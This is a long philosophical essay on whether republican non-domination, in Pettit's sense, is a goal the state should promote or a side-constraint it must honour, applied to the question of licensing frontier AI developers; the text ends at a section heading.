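# Non-domination as a goal or a side-constraint in AI governance

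## What domination is, and what it means to promote or honour a value

Non-domination is a conception of political freedom in which a person is free when nobody holds unchecked power over their choices. Someone subject to such power is unfree even if the holder never uses it. The idea comes from the Roman republic, where a *dominus* was the master of a slave, and writers from Machiavelli to the American founders took it up. Since the 1980s, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have revived it as a political theory. Its adherents call themselves republicans after this tradition, not after a political party.

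The idea matters for AI because a few companies and governments control the most capable AI systems, which may come to give them a great deal of power over everyone else. One proposed remedy is to require developers to get a licence before they train or release such a system. A republican may object that this gives power to the officials who grant the licences. The strength of that objection depends partly on who would dominate whom, and partly on the older philosophical question of whether a state should produce as much non-domination as it can or must above all avoid dominating anyone itself.

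### The employer who fires nobody

Suppose an employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. During an election, the employer lets staff say what they like, and the worker speaks out without being punished. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that the worker was still not free to speak, because they could do so only with the employer's permission.

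The example shows the difference between interference and domination. An agent *interferes* with a person's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of the options, or by credibly threatening to do so. Firing the worker for speaking would replace the option "speak and keep the job" with "speak and lose the job". Falsely telling the worker that the law forbids political talk before an election would misrepresent the option of speaking. *Domination* is being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it, so the employer in the example dominates the worker without ever interfering.

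The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, equates freedom with the absence of interference, so a person is free when every door in front of them is open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that even when the doors are all open, a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a sharper example, in which a slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffers less interference over time. On Berlin's view the slave is becoming freer, which is hard to accept.

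Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that "non-domination" is only an obscure term for security against interference. Pettit replies that a very kind master also offers security but is still a master. In the 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes two grounds for worry: the probability that the powerful agent will interfere, and the power itself, which remains however small that probability gets. Readers who aren't worried by the power itself will find much of republicanism exaggerated.

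This power is traditionally called *arbitrary power*, meaning power that its holder can use more or less at will, unchecked by those subject to it. Arbitrary here does not mean random or unjust. A slave who can predict the master perfectly is still dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's that shows how a check prevents domination. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with at least a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can and will refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he holds the keys on her instructions and answers to her for them. Republicans disagree about what makes a check sufficient. Some accept reliable rules that everyone concerned knows, while others, including Pettit, want the people subject to the power to share in controlling it.

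The dominating agent also has to exist. Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, has objected that on the republican view everyone is always dominated, since other people could always band together against anyone. Pettit replies that the possibility that an agent who can interfere might come about is different from the existence of such an agent. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if and only if each knows that the rest would back them in throwing the newcomer out. By the same reasoning, a company that may acquire unchecked power over the public in five years does not dominate anyone with that power today, though the prospect is a reason for concern in proportion to its probability.

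Some theorists think a social structure can dominate people with no dominator behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of warehouse workers whose workloads and paid hours depend on an algorithm, with no human boss to argue with. The usual republican reply is that agents dominate through systems, so the dominator here would be the firm that runs the algorithm.

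### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

People need protection in only some of their choices, and republicans care most about the *basic liberties*, the choices that are important to living well in a society and that all its members can exercise together. Pettit lists speech, religion, association, movement, changing one's job, and owning and trading under accepted rules. Driving on whichever side of the road one likes is not a basic liberty, because people cannot all do it at once. Neither is addressing an audience whenever one likes, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone did it. The list varies with culture and technology, so whether it now includes using or building powerful AI is open to argument. Pettit also accepts that domination matters only for its effect on natural persons. A regulator's power over an AI company therefore matters only for its effect on the individuals in the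 company and on anyone else whose choices it reaches.

Under Pettit's *eyeball test*, people have adequate protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on another's power to interfere. The test depends on reasons rather than feelings, so the result doesn't change if a timid person flinches before somebody harmless or a brave one stares down a tyrant. It doesn't require total insulation, since Pettit allows that some penalties are too trivial to matter and that social norms sometimes restrain the rich without help from the law. A worker who can lose a job for a remark about the government has good reason to defer, but a legal right against such dismissal, enforced by a tribunal, would remove most of that reason.

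Domination also comes in degrees. An agent's power over a choice may be lasting or brief, may allow the agent to impose a small penalty or to prevent the choice outright, and may be easy or difficult to use.

### Private and public domination

*Private domination* is domination by persons, firms or groups other than the state, such as an employer or a husband with legal powers over his wife. *Public domination* is domination by the state or its officials, such as an inspector who can close any shop he dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republicans had separate words for the two, *dominium* and *imperium*.

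The usual remedy for private domination is law, which needs a state to make and enforce it. Pettit concedes that a state able to protect its citizens in this way probably has enough power to dominate them. The tribunal protects the worker if it must follow published rules, hear both sides and allow appeals. If its chairman can rule as he pleases, he dominates the employer and perhaps the worker too. Public domination therefore depends on how much of the state's power is unchecked, so giving the state more power need not increase it.

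### One abuse or five

Suppose five inspectors in a city office are each about to close a shop because its owner criticised them. Their supervisor can stop them only by closing a sixth shop on an invented charge, which will set off an outside inquiry and freeze the inspectors' powers.

To *promote* a value is to act so that there is as much of it as possible overall, whoever brings it about. To *honour* a value is to respect it in one's own conduct, even when violating it would produce more of it overall. A supervisor who promotes freedom from abuse closes the sixth shop to save the other five, while one who honours it leaves the sixth shop alone, although five other owners then lose theirs. The two supervisors can agree on how bad abuse is and on how many owners would lose their shops either way.

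Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, draws the same distinction between two kinds of pacifist. One refuses to commit violence even if refusing means more violence in the world, while the other would fight a war if it really would end all wars. Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed over the Second. As that history suggests, promoting and honouring a value often require the same conduct, and they require different conduct only in unlucky circumstances. Promoting a value does not require calculating totals before every act, since following a settled rule may promote it better.

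Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, introduced the term *side-constraint* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side-constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer people cross that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the standard case. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. The constraint allows A to stop W by any permissible means but forbids A to kill B, even to prevent the three killings.

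Nozick contrasted this with what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise total rights violations, whoever commits them. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* describes a consequence he disliked, that the authorities could punish a person they know to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise do worse. He preferred constraints because people live separate lives, and the innocent person gets nothing back from the good the punishment does for others. Nozick left open a possible exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror", so even his constraints may not be absolute.

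Nozick's constraints protect rights to life, liberty and property, but non-domination can be treated as a constraint in the same way. On the *goal reading*, which is Pettit's own, the state should promote non-domination. On the *constraint reading*, the state must never itself dominate anyone, even to reduce domination overall.

### What counts as AI licensing

Under *AI licensing*, developers may legally train or release the most capable AI systems only with permission that officials can refuse or withdraw. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* proposes a law banning unlicensed training, with criminal liability where the models are very high-risk. The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to turn its AI Security Institute into a regulator that licenses "frontier" developers, those building the most capable systems.

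Most existing law is much lighter than a licensing regime. New York's act obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). California also has a frontier AI law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Under these laws, a developer must disclose information and may pay a fine for breaking a rule, but it needs nobody's permission to release a model. Under a licence, the licensing office can stop a release by failing to answer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American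 states had passed the modest measures that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills won little support.

A government can also act as if it had a licensing law when it has none. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls ten days later to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. It also reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch in July. This falls outside the definition of AI licensing because no law requires the permission, but a republican would not think this makes it any better. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About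 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, observed in October that the administration had still not published its framework, and a rule that is not published does little to constrain anyone.

### Four arrangements of control

An *arrangement of control* is a way of distributing power over frontier AI, and licensing is only one of several.

With *a few unlicensed developers*, a handful of companies train and release the most capable systems as they see fit, subject to general law and perhaps disclosure duties. Those companies hold most of whatever unchecked power the systems confer.

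Under *accountable licensing*, the companies need permission from an office that applies published criteria and answers to courts and a legislature. Developers keep some power, officials gain some, and the checks on either group may work well or badly.

*One state project* brings frontier AI development into a single government-run programme. The state takes over most of the power that private companies held over the frontier.

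In an *open release of model weights*, developers publish the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing hardware can run and alter the model. No company or official can then cut off a user's access, and nobody can take the model back from a user who uses it against other people.

Suppose that licensing would leave some officials with unchecked power, say to refuse a licence to a company whose owner has annoyed a minister, but would remove a larger amount of unchecked power from developers and from people who misuse their systems. If non-domination is a constraint, it rules out licensing, however much unchecked power licensing removes elsewhere. If non-domination is a goal, the verdict depends on *total domination*, the sum of domination that everyone bears from all sources, and licensing might lead to more or less of it than the alternatives.

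The question arises only so far as the licensing power is not fully controlled. A licensing office under full control is like Bob with the keys. It interferes when it refuses a licence, but it dominates nobody, so a republican has no grounds to object on either reading. Developers might still resent the delay and expense, just as most people would not want to live in the community that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines, where the rules are never arbitrary but regulate life down to the tiniest detail. These are complaints about interference, and anyone who makes them against licensing needs an argument other than non-domination.

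## Establishing what Pettit says: a goal for the state to promote

Anyone who objects to AI licensing in the name of non-domination will probably cite Pettit, but how well he supports the objection depends on whether he treats non-domination as a goal or a constraint. If it is a goal, the objector has to show that licensing would leave more domination in place than some alternative would. If it is a constraint, the objector only has to show that licensing officials would dominate somebody. Pettit treated it as a goal in 1997 and defended that view again in 2017. In other work he calls for adequate and equal protection, and he distinguishes the legitimacy of a state from the justice of its society. Both positions make it harder to describe his view as simply maximising non-domination.

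### The argument of 1997

The main text is a section of Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997, pp. 97–102). The section's title in the Spanish edition, *Republicanismo*, means "Non-domination is a goal, not a constraint". Pettit there equates promoting a good with maximising its expected realisation. He takes respecting or honouring a good to mean acting in the way that would produce the most of it if everyone else did the same. A state that respects peace in this sense behaves as it would in a world of peaceful states, even while a neighbour is massing troops.

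A state that treats non-domination as a goal would have whatever constitution gives its people the most expected non-domination. If it treated non-domination as a constraint instead, its constitution would contain no domination, even if one that allowed some would protect people better.

A state that had to respect non-domination as a constraint could still govern, because a law under proper control interferes without dominating. If the state instead had to respect freedom from interference, it could hardly make laws, since every law coerces somebody, and Pettit remarks that anarchism would seem to be the only option left. (Nozick tried to avoid this result by arguing that a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights.) In a footnote, Pettit sketches a republicanism that treats non-domination as a constraint, built on natural and perhaps absolute rights against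 arbitrary interference. He calls it a deontological version of republican thought, meaning one that starts from duties rather than results, and allows that some eighteenth-century republicans may have held it. By his own account, then, the constraint reading is a coherent republican position, though he does not hold it himself.

Pettit looks for support in the republican tradition, though he admits that no earlier republican put the question in these terms. He points out that nearly all of them treated the choice of institutions as an open, empirical question. Machiavelli thought that where a people had become too corrupt to live under proper laws, a prince with almost absolute power might serve freedom best. Locke defended royal prerogative as well as the people's right to resist. Montesquieu, defending laws aimed at a single citizen, thought it occasionally right to draw a veil over liberty.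 Pettit argues that if these writers had wanted the state to respect non-domination, they would not have left the question so open, because respecting it means behaving the same way whatever the circumstances.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the state must never dominate still has to find out which institutions dominate, and that depends on whether courts and elections restrain officials. Pettit also cites Alexander Hamilton's list, in the *Federalist Papers*, of modern improvements in government, such as separated powers and judges who keep their posts during good behaviour, but the list fits either reading. Machiavelli's prince is better evidence for the goal reading, since almost absolute power is clearly a form of domination. On the other side, many English republicans often invoked natural rights, and Pettit's only reply is that he is inclined to take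 "natural" as rhetoric. What the older republicans believed is therefore a matter of interpretation.

Two examples make Pettit's view clear. He supposes that maximising non-domination might require giving parliament special, unrestricted powers in some area, or giving judges wide latitude in sentencing for certain crimes. Either would depart from a perfect constitution. He says the state should tolerate such departures if they are the most effective way to increase non-domination overall, and that insisting on the abstract ideal would be a kind of fetishism. These passages are the closest in the argument to AI licensing. In both, officials hold some power that nobody fully controls, and the state accepts this because it reduces domination overall.

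A few pages later, Pettit warns that as a state acquires the armies, police forces and intelligence services it needs to protect people better, it can become a greater threat to non-domination than any it was meant to remove. In context, this is a claim about consequences, though on its own it could be mistaken for a constraint. Pettit's point is that beyond some level, more protection by the state produces more domination than it prevents. This gives someone who wants to promote non-domination a strong reason to keep the state weak in some respects, but only where more protection would have that effect.

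"Promote" can also mislead by suggesting that institutions are a cause and freedom a later effect. Pettit compares good institutions to antibodies, and repeats the comparison in 2026. Having antibodies is part of being immune, not a cause of immunity that arrives later. In the same way, a worker whose employer must answer to a fair tribunal is free of the employer's unchecked power as soon as the tribunal is in place, even before it hears a case. Promoting non-domination therefore means choosing the institutions that give people the most protection, rather than those that happen to be followed by the fewest abuses.

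### The concession on page 102

Pettit recommends the goal reading only "in the first instance", and explains this qualification at the end of the passage. Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, quotes the explanation in English while arguing that Pettit makes domination by the state too easy to justify. Pettit writes that if promoting non-domination required arrangements that were "intuitively repulsive to our moral sense", we might doubt that non-domination was an adequate ideal. If we remained confident of the ideal, we might instead doubt that the right policy was "promoting the ideal rather than honouring it".

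Suppose the surest way to reduce domination by AI companies were to let a minister detain their engineers without trial, and that doing so would also reduce domination overall. Someone who still found the policy repulsive could conclude that non-domination is the wrong ideal for politics, or could keep the ideal and hold that the state must honour it rather than promote it.

Another possibility is that the sense of repulsion is mistaken. Pettit tests his theory by *reflective equilibrium*, a method he takes from the American philosopher John Rawls. One compares a principle with one's considered judgements about particular cases and adjusts either until they fit. Pettit is convinced that his theory passes. Where it conflicts with people's intuitions, he thinks they will, on reflection, be unable to resist revising those intuitions.

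Pettit's concession is therefore conditional, and he denies that the condition holds. The concession concerns a test of the theory as a whole, so it doesn't permit an official to switch from promoting to honouring whenever a particular case feels uncomfortable. An opponent of AI licensing who relies on page 102 has to show that the arrangement remains repulsive on reflection. That would be harder to show for an office that issues permits, as states already do for medicines and aircraft, than for licensing with secret criteria and no appeal.

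### Before and after *Republicanism*

Pettit held this view before he wrote the book. For a fuller defence of goals against constraints, he refers readers to the third chapter of *Not Just Deserts* (1990), which he wrote with the criminologist John Braithwaite. *Not Just Deserts* is a theory of criminal justice, and it rejects the view that the point of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve. Braithwaite and Pettit proposed that the criminal justice system should promote "dominion", their name for republican freedom. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit recalls that he reformulated the idea as "anti-power" in 1996 and called it non-domination in 1997.

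Criminal justice is a demanding place to start because police officers, prosecutors and judges protect people from domination by others, but also hold some of the most frightening powers a state has. Anyone who wants them to promote freedom has to ask from the outset how much power to give them. The 1997 example of sentencing discretion also comes from criminal justice.

In a note to the 2024 chapter, Pettit lists ideas that he introduced or clarified after 1997, including the priority of the free person over the free choice, the eyeball test, and the difference between domination by agents and domination that social structures facilitate. The list doesn't include a move from goals to constraints. This omission is only weak evidence that he made no such move, since the list is limited to ideas prominent in that chapter, but other texts provide more direct evidence. Pettit (2009) named non-domination,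 "equally shared amongst people", as the primary ideal for government to promote.

Pettit (2017) is more explicit in *Political realism meets civic republicanism*. He proposes five tests for a realistic political philosophy. One of them, which he calls "anti-deontologism", requires that the theory give citizens a target to pursue together and not merely a constraint to satisfy. He describes republicanism as "target-centered, indeed consequentialist", where consequentialism is the view that results determine what ought to be done.

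In that paper Pettit argues against Rawls, whose theory specifies the principles that a just society would impose if everyone complied with them. If many wealthy people don't do their part, Pettit says, one may condemn them, but Rawls gives no answer about what the society should do next. A target avoids this problem because it can be achieved to different degrees. One can rank imperfect regimes by how much non-domination each is likely to achieve, for how many people and how securely. Pettit admits that some rankings will be indeterminate, as they are when people compare countries for poverty.

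This argument doesn't refute the constraint reading in the form that matters for licensing. A rule that the state must never dominate applies whether or not companies and citizens behave well, so it still guides the state when compliance is poor. It stops being useful when every available arrangement involves some domination by officials, because it then rules them all out without ranking them. This may well be true of choices about AI, since governments hold a good deal of power over developers even without a licensing law. The 2017 paper shows that Pettit still held the goal reading twenty years later, and it gives a reason for wanting some kind of goal, but no reason against having a constraint as well. In 1997 he had already said that the two don't strictly exclude each other.

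### Adequate and equal security

In the 2026 paper, Pettit asks whom a person should complain to about domination. Often there is an offender, but not always. A new technology can make people's hard-earned skills redundant and leave them open to exploitation, although nobody meant to harm them. The only party to complain to may then be "a bystander", and he gives the state as an example of a bystander able to put things right. He adds that the urge to find somebody to blame can distract people from rebuilding their institutions.

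If non-domination were only a limit on the state's own conduct, a state that had dominated nobody would bear no blame for domination. On Pettit's account it may bear a great deal, which fits the goal reading. But the remark about bystanders isn't conclusive, because a defender of constraints can accept that the state has a duty to help and add that it must do so without dominating anyone. The remark also doesn't address whether the state may dominate a few people to protect many. Pettit's answer to that question is in his 1997 discussion of parliament's special powers.

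In the same paper, Pettit also asks for an *adequate* degree of security in the basic liberties, held *equally* by all, which fits less well with maximising. A maximising state would regard no level of security as adequate, and it might accept a great loss to one person for a slightly larger total gain spread over thousands of others. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit declines to define free persons by the "quantum" of free choice they enjoy because, he says, they are meant to be equally free and a quantum would in any case be hard to measure.

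Aiming for "adequate and equal" non-domination probably does not mean giving up promotion. "Adequate and equal" describes what the state should bring about, whereas "promote" and "honour" describe what it should do with a value. A health service that aims to bring every child up to a safe level of vaccination still has a goal, even though it does not want to give as many injections as possible. In 2017 Pettit called the equal enjoyment of non-domination a scalar value, which suggests that he sees no conflict between equality and promotion. However, total domination is no longer the only measure of success. An arrangement for controlling AI could have the lowest total domination and still leave a minority without adequate protection, which would give Pettit a reason to reject it.

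McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, thinks the tension is more fundamental. McBride divides Pettit's theory into three parts: the ideal of freedom, an account of constitutional democracy, and an "overarching consequentialist moral framework". McBride wants to detach the ideal from that framework, so that non-domination could be one important good among several in a theory founded on equal respect. The proposal confirms that the framework is Pettit's and that a person can accept his conception of freedom without it.

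McBride's best evidence of tension is a passage from *Just Freedom* (2014), where Pettit says that an egalitarian constraint "always applies". Before anyone can back a proposal, it has to treat all citizens as equals and nobody as special. McBride reads this as an absolute constraint on public policy, and the wording supports that reading. But the constraint forbids much less than a ban on domination by the state would. It would rule out a licensing law that exempted the president's friends, or one that barred members of some religion from running AI companies. It would not rule out a law that gave officials too much discretion over all applicants alike, because that law would treat no one as special. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, are the standard example of people who promote a value, and they also insist on counting everyone equally.

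In the same article, McBride also wonders what "promoting" non-domination adds to honouring it, since Pettit relies on qualitative tests such as the eyeball test and shows little interest in quantifying gains in freedom. It is true that a follower of Kant could use the eyeball test too, so the test doesn't distinguish promoting from honouring. The two differ only over trades, in which the state accepts some domination in one place to remove more elsewhere. McBride suggests that such trades trouble Pettit less than they trouble utilitarians, because Pettit wants to maximise the freedom of distinct individuals rather than a sum of welfare. This helps only to the extent that equality is part of the goal. A state can trade one individual's freedom against another's just as it can trade their happiness, and in 1997 Pettit was willing to allow this.

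### Whether legitimacy works as a constraint

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit devotes one chapter to social justice, which concerns citizens' domination of one another, and another to political legitimacy, which concerns the state's domination of citizens. He keeps this division in 2026, discussing first what the state should do and then what it should be. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit says that people need a body that guards them against private domination without itself practising public domination. The second requirement sounds very like a side-constraint.

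A benevolent dictator might stamp out domination by husbands, employers and corporations while answering to nobody. The society might do well by the standard of social justice, but the state would be illegitimate, and plausibly no amount of good employment law could make up for this. McBride describes how Pettit changed his definition of domination in a way that excludes such rulers more firmly. In 1997, Pettit held that interference was not arbitrary if something forced it to track the interests and ideas of the people who suffered it. Since 2012 he has defined domination as exposure to *uncontrolled* interference, so people must share in controlling the state to be free of public domination.

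The dictator example doesn't show whether legitimacy is a constraint, because someone who treats non-domination as a goal to promote would also condemn the dictatorship. A ruler with unchecked power over every citizen's every choice dominates the entire population, and this would probably outweigh whatever the ruler had done to reduce domination by employers. A test would need a case in which a little uncontrolled public power removes a lot of private domination. Licensing might be such a case, but neither the 2024 chapter nor the 2026 paper discusses one.

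They do contain a standard for the state as a whole, which Pettit calls the *tough-luck test*. Somebody is always unhappy with a public decision, such as the householder who learns that the government will build a prison next door. The state passes the test if its decision-making gives such people good reason to think the decision was just bad luck, and not necessarily the work of officials hostile or indifferent to them. Pettit thinks this requires citizens to have an equal share in an adequate system of control over government, through elections, courts, public protest and legal limits on what officials may do.

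According to Pettit, a decision can pass the test even if hostility played some part in it, provided that the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision anyway. If an official with a grudge refuses a developer a licence, the developer has no complaint about domination on this score so long as an impartial official following the same procedures would also have refused. But if the official could refuse anyone at will and no appeal was possible, the developer would have good reason to suspect more than bad luck.

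Pettit's texts thus separate legitimacy from justice. Reading legitimacy as a constraint is an interpretation, though a reasonable one, since he states two requirements and never says how much success in one can make up for failure in the other. But he could equally be describing two goals, or two parts of one goal. Legitimacy would require an absolute ban on public domination only if a state must never accept any loss of legitimacy, however small, for any gain in justice, however large. Pettit doesn't say this in 2024 or 2026, and his tolerance of special powers in 1997 suggests otherwise.

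### Citing Pettit against a licence

It is a mistake to cite Pettit for an absolute ban on domination by the state, because he rejected the premise that the state must never dominate anyone in print in 1997. An argument from his work against setting up a licensing office would need that premise. It may well be true that the office would hold unchecked power over developers, and that unchecked power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it, but it doesn't follow from these two claims alone that the state may not set up the office.

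Pettit treats non-domination as a goal, but he is easily misread as treating it as a constraint. He condemns unused power in uncompromising terms, and he often writes about constraints, including rule-of-law constraints, a division of powers, and basic liberties so entrenched that ordinary majorities can't remove them. These are legal limits on officials. Someone who wants to promote non-domination has good reason to want them, just as a hospital that wants fewer infections may order surgeons to wash their hands without exception. Strict rules within the constitution don't make non-domination itself a constraint on which constitution to have.

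Supporters of licensing can't claim Pettit's unconditional support either. He doesn't think every law that lowers total domination is acceptable, because he also wants protection to be adequate and equal and the state to be under popular control.

Someone who wants a real ban can cite the rights-based republicanism in the 1997 footnote, but Pettit describes that position without sharing it, so they would have to argue for it on other grounds. An objector who stays with Pettit can still argue that the office might create more domination than it removed, leave some people without adequate protection, or escape the control of the public it was supposed to serve. All three objections depend on how the office would work in practice, and the first also depends on the alternatives. By contrast, Pettit says that the egalitarian constraint always applies, so the complaint that a licensing law favours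 some people over others would stand even if every alternative to the law left people with more domination.

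## Deciding whether non-domination should bind as a constraint instead

Pettit may be wrong to treat non-domination as a goal. Several philosophers accept something close to his account of freedom but think non-domination constrains what the state may do. If they are right, the state may not set up a licensing office that would dominate even a few people, however many others the office would protect.

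Putting non-domination before all other goals is a weaker commitment than treating it as a side-constraint. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, note that some republicans give non-domination absolute weight, either as a side-constraint or through a priority rule. A state that follows a priority rule will never accept more domination for the sake of economic growth, but it may still subject one person to domination to free two others. A side-constraint also restricts trades between one person's freedom and another's.

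### Saenz's objections to a goal

Saenz thinks that some acts are wrong however well they promote non-domination, and objects that Pettit gives no basis for identifying which such acts a state must not commit. The objection is not that states abuse their power, since no theory of what people ought to do can stop them from doing something else.

This is partly unfair. On the goal reading, a state acts wrongly whenever it could have achieved more non-domination by doing something else, and that condemns most tyranny. But the goal reading sets no limit that holds regardless of the total amount of non-domination, so it gives no particular person a guarantee they can rely on.

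Some of the criticism is also out of date. Saenz argues that under Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, a government could ban soda and make everyone exercise for an hour a day without dominating anyone. Under Pettit's later definition, a government avoids domination only if the people control it, so being right about what is good for them isn't enough.

Saenz argues more convincingly that Pettit's appeal to reflective equilibrium begs the question, because the dispute is about whether promoting non-domination would require repulsive acts. Pettit could answer that he describes his preferred institutions at length and readers can judge them for themselves. But this would show only that promoting non-domination leads to decent institutions in the circumstances he expects. Critics who want a constraint worry about unlucky circumstances, in which detaining a few engineers without trial would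 reduce domination overall. Saenz thinks Pettit could rule this out only by adopting liberal principles that no "greater goal" can override, which would mean giving up on promotion.

Pettit claims that a low probability of interference doesn't make people free. In another argument, Saenz uses this claim against him to conclude that citizens can't be secure under a state that merely promotes non-domination, since it will protect each of them only as long as doing so promotes non-domination overall.

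If citizens control when the state may trade one person's protection for another's, through published laws and independent courts, no official can make that trade at will. But if ministers can make it whenever they judge it worthwhile, everyone's freedom depends on the ministers, and Pettit would have to call that domination. This is a reason to bind officials by fixed rules, which Pettit already favours, but not to give up non-domination as a goal.

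Saenz also suggests that non-domination calls for a theory of duties because it is the absence of something. This is unconvincing, since an absence can be a good goal, as the absence of smallpox was. But Saenz is right that Pettit's worry about rights leading to anarchism applies to Nozick and not to Rawls, who gives rights priority and still leaves the state plenty to do.

These arguments allow for a constraint, but they don't show why protecting one person should come before protecting several. Showing that requires an account of what the state owes each person.

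### The right to justification and equal standing

The philosopher Rainer Forst offers such an account in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* (2013). He derives non-domination from the principle that nobody should be subject to norms or arrangements that others can't justify to them as free and equal. Each person therefore has a *right to justification*. Forst uses "domination" for rule without adequate justification, whereas Pettit uses it for unchecked power. The two usually go together, because an arrangement that leaves people subject to someone else's unchecked power is hard to justify to them.

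In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, Forst (2014) explains the idea by criticising a common picture of justice, in which a mother divides a cake. He says philosophers argue over the size of the slices and forget to ask who made the cake and who gets to play the mother. For Forst, the basic question is "not what you have but how you are treated". He says a dictatorship that secured everyone's basic capabilities might in some respects be better than a destitute democracy, but it wouldn't be more just.

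A planner who minimises total domination resembles the mother with the cake. Even if the planner finds the arrangement with the lowest total, the people who remain under another's power can ask for a reason they could accept as equals, and the lower total may not be one.

Forst requires the reasons for an arrangement to meet two criteria, though not everybody has to agree with them: *reciprocity* (nobody may claim what they deny to others or impose their own values and interests on them) and *generality* (everyone affected could share the reasons). The worst off have a qualified veto over arrangements that violate their basic standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forst suggests that non-domination is a side-constraint, and its defenders must then rank it against other side-constraints. Under a licensing law, for example, non-domination might conflict with a right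 to publish one's research.

Finlayson (2020), in *A Frankfurter in Königsberg*, objects that Forst's principle is badly formulated and gives an inadequate account of what makes actions wrong. The second objection is serious if the principle is meant to explain a constraint. When an official jails a critic, the jailing itself seems wrong, and the official has no acceptable justification because it is wrong. If so, appealing to the right to justification mostly restates the constraint.

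Other Kantian republicans start from Kant's legal philosophy, in which everyone has an innate right to independence from constraint by another's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Mikalsen (2025), in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, compares this right with Pettit's non-domination. Both Kant and Pettit treat slavery as the opposite of freedom, but for Kantians the fundamental wrong is that the owner treats the slave as a mere means. A doctor who treats patients without their consent commits a lesser wrong of this kind, even if the patients would recognise the treatment as good for them, because the doctor has drawn them into a purpose they didn't choose.

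Mikalsen describes Kant's concept of right as a restraint on how people may pursue their ends, in contrast to the good that Pettit wants to maximise. People don't have to make universal freedom their aim, but they must act compatibly with it. This view doesn't lead to anarchism, because Kant thought that people without public laws inevitably impose one-sided constraints on each other, and so have a duty to live under a state. The state must keep improving the conditions of freedom, but only by means compatible with each citizen's innate right.

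This justifies the constraint reading more clearly than Saenz does. If people have equal standing, an official may not hold one of them at his mercy merely because doing so benefits the rest.

### Pettit's reply to Forst

Forst sees a tension in Pettit's work between respect for autonomous persons and consequentialism. Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, replies that they disagree about surprisingly little. He readily accepts that people have a right to justification, because the republican ideal of a free person already presupposes someone who deserves respect as an equal. He concedes that he perhaps gave free choice too large a role in 1997.

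He then argues that someone who cares about results can value respect almost as Forst does. On his account, mutual respect is the most prominent good that people can give one another as creatures who reason together. To give it, they must not deceive or coerce each other or otherwise violate the norms of conversation, and they must hold to this *robustly*, across a large range of possible situations. An official who never lies to applicants, but only because lying happens to be inconvenient this year, doesn't respect them.

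Pettit says this leaves one difference. If respect is a good, other goods may sometimes outweigh it, whereas Forst finds it hard to imagine a value that could trump the right to justification. Pettit asks, "But why is that a problem?" Whether respect is a good or a right, he thinks we might override the demand not to kill someone if killing them were the only way to save millions of lives, which is the exception Nozick left open.

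The reply works better for robustness than for this remaining difference. A state ready to sacrifice anyone for a slightly better total doesn't respect the people it happens to leave alone. To promote respect, it has to become a state that won't readily make such trades, and in ordinary politics this would look much like honouring respect.

However, the example of saving millions is too easy, because many defenders of constraints would make an exception there too. Cases are harder when a state could withhold respect from one person so that five others receive it. Because this trade increases respect itself rather than some other good, a theory that tells the state to promote respect seems to recommend it. Pettit can reply that respect must hold here too, but he requires it only across "a large range" of situations, so he has to say whether that range includes this one. His willingness in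 1997 to let parliament hold special powers suggests that he accepts some trades of this kind, at least for non-domination.

Pettit also answers the charge that his republicanism makes people passive beneficiaries of good institutions. He says that in the eyeball test, the weaker party's judgement and testimony determine whether there is good reason for fear. He also welcomes Forst's proposal to build opportunities to challenge laws into lawmaking itself, writing that he "can only enthuse".

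Pettit ends with another possible disagreement with Forst, over whether citizens democratically choose certain protections because these will free them from domination, or whether the protections free them because the citizens chose them. Pettit strongly favours the first view and suspects that Forst favours the second. If Pettit is right, a legislature could pass a licensing law by a fair procedure and still be mistaken about whether it protects people. On the view he attributes to Forst, the vote would be part of what makes the law non-dominating.

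### Why not commit one breach to prevent five?

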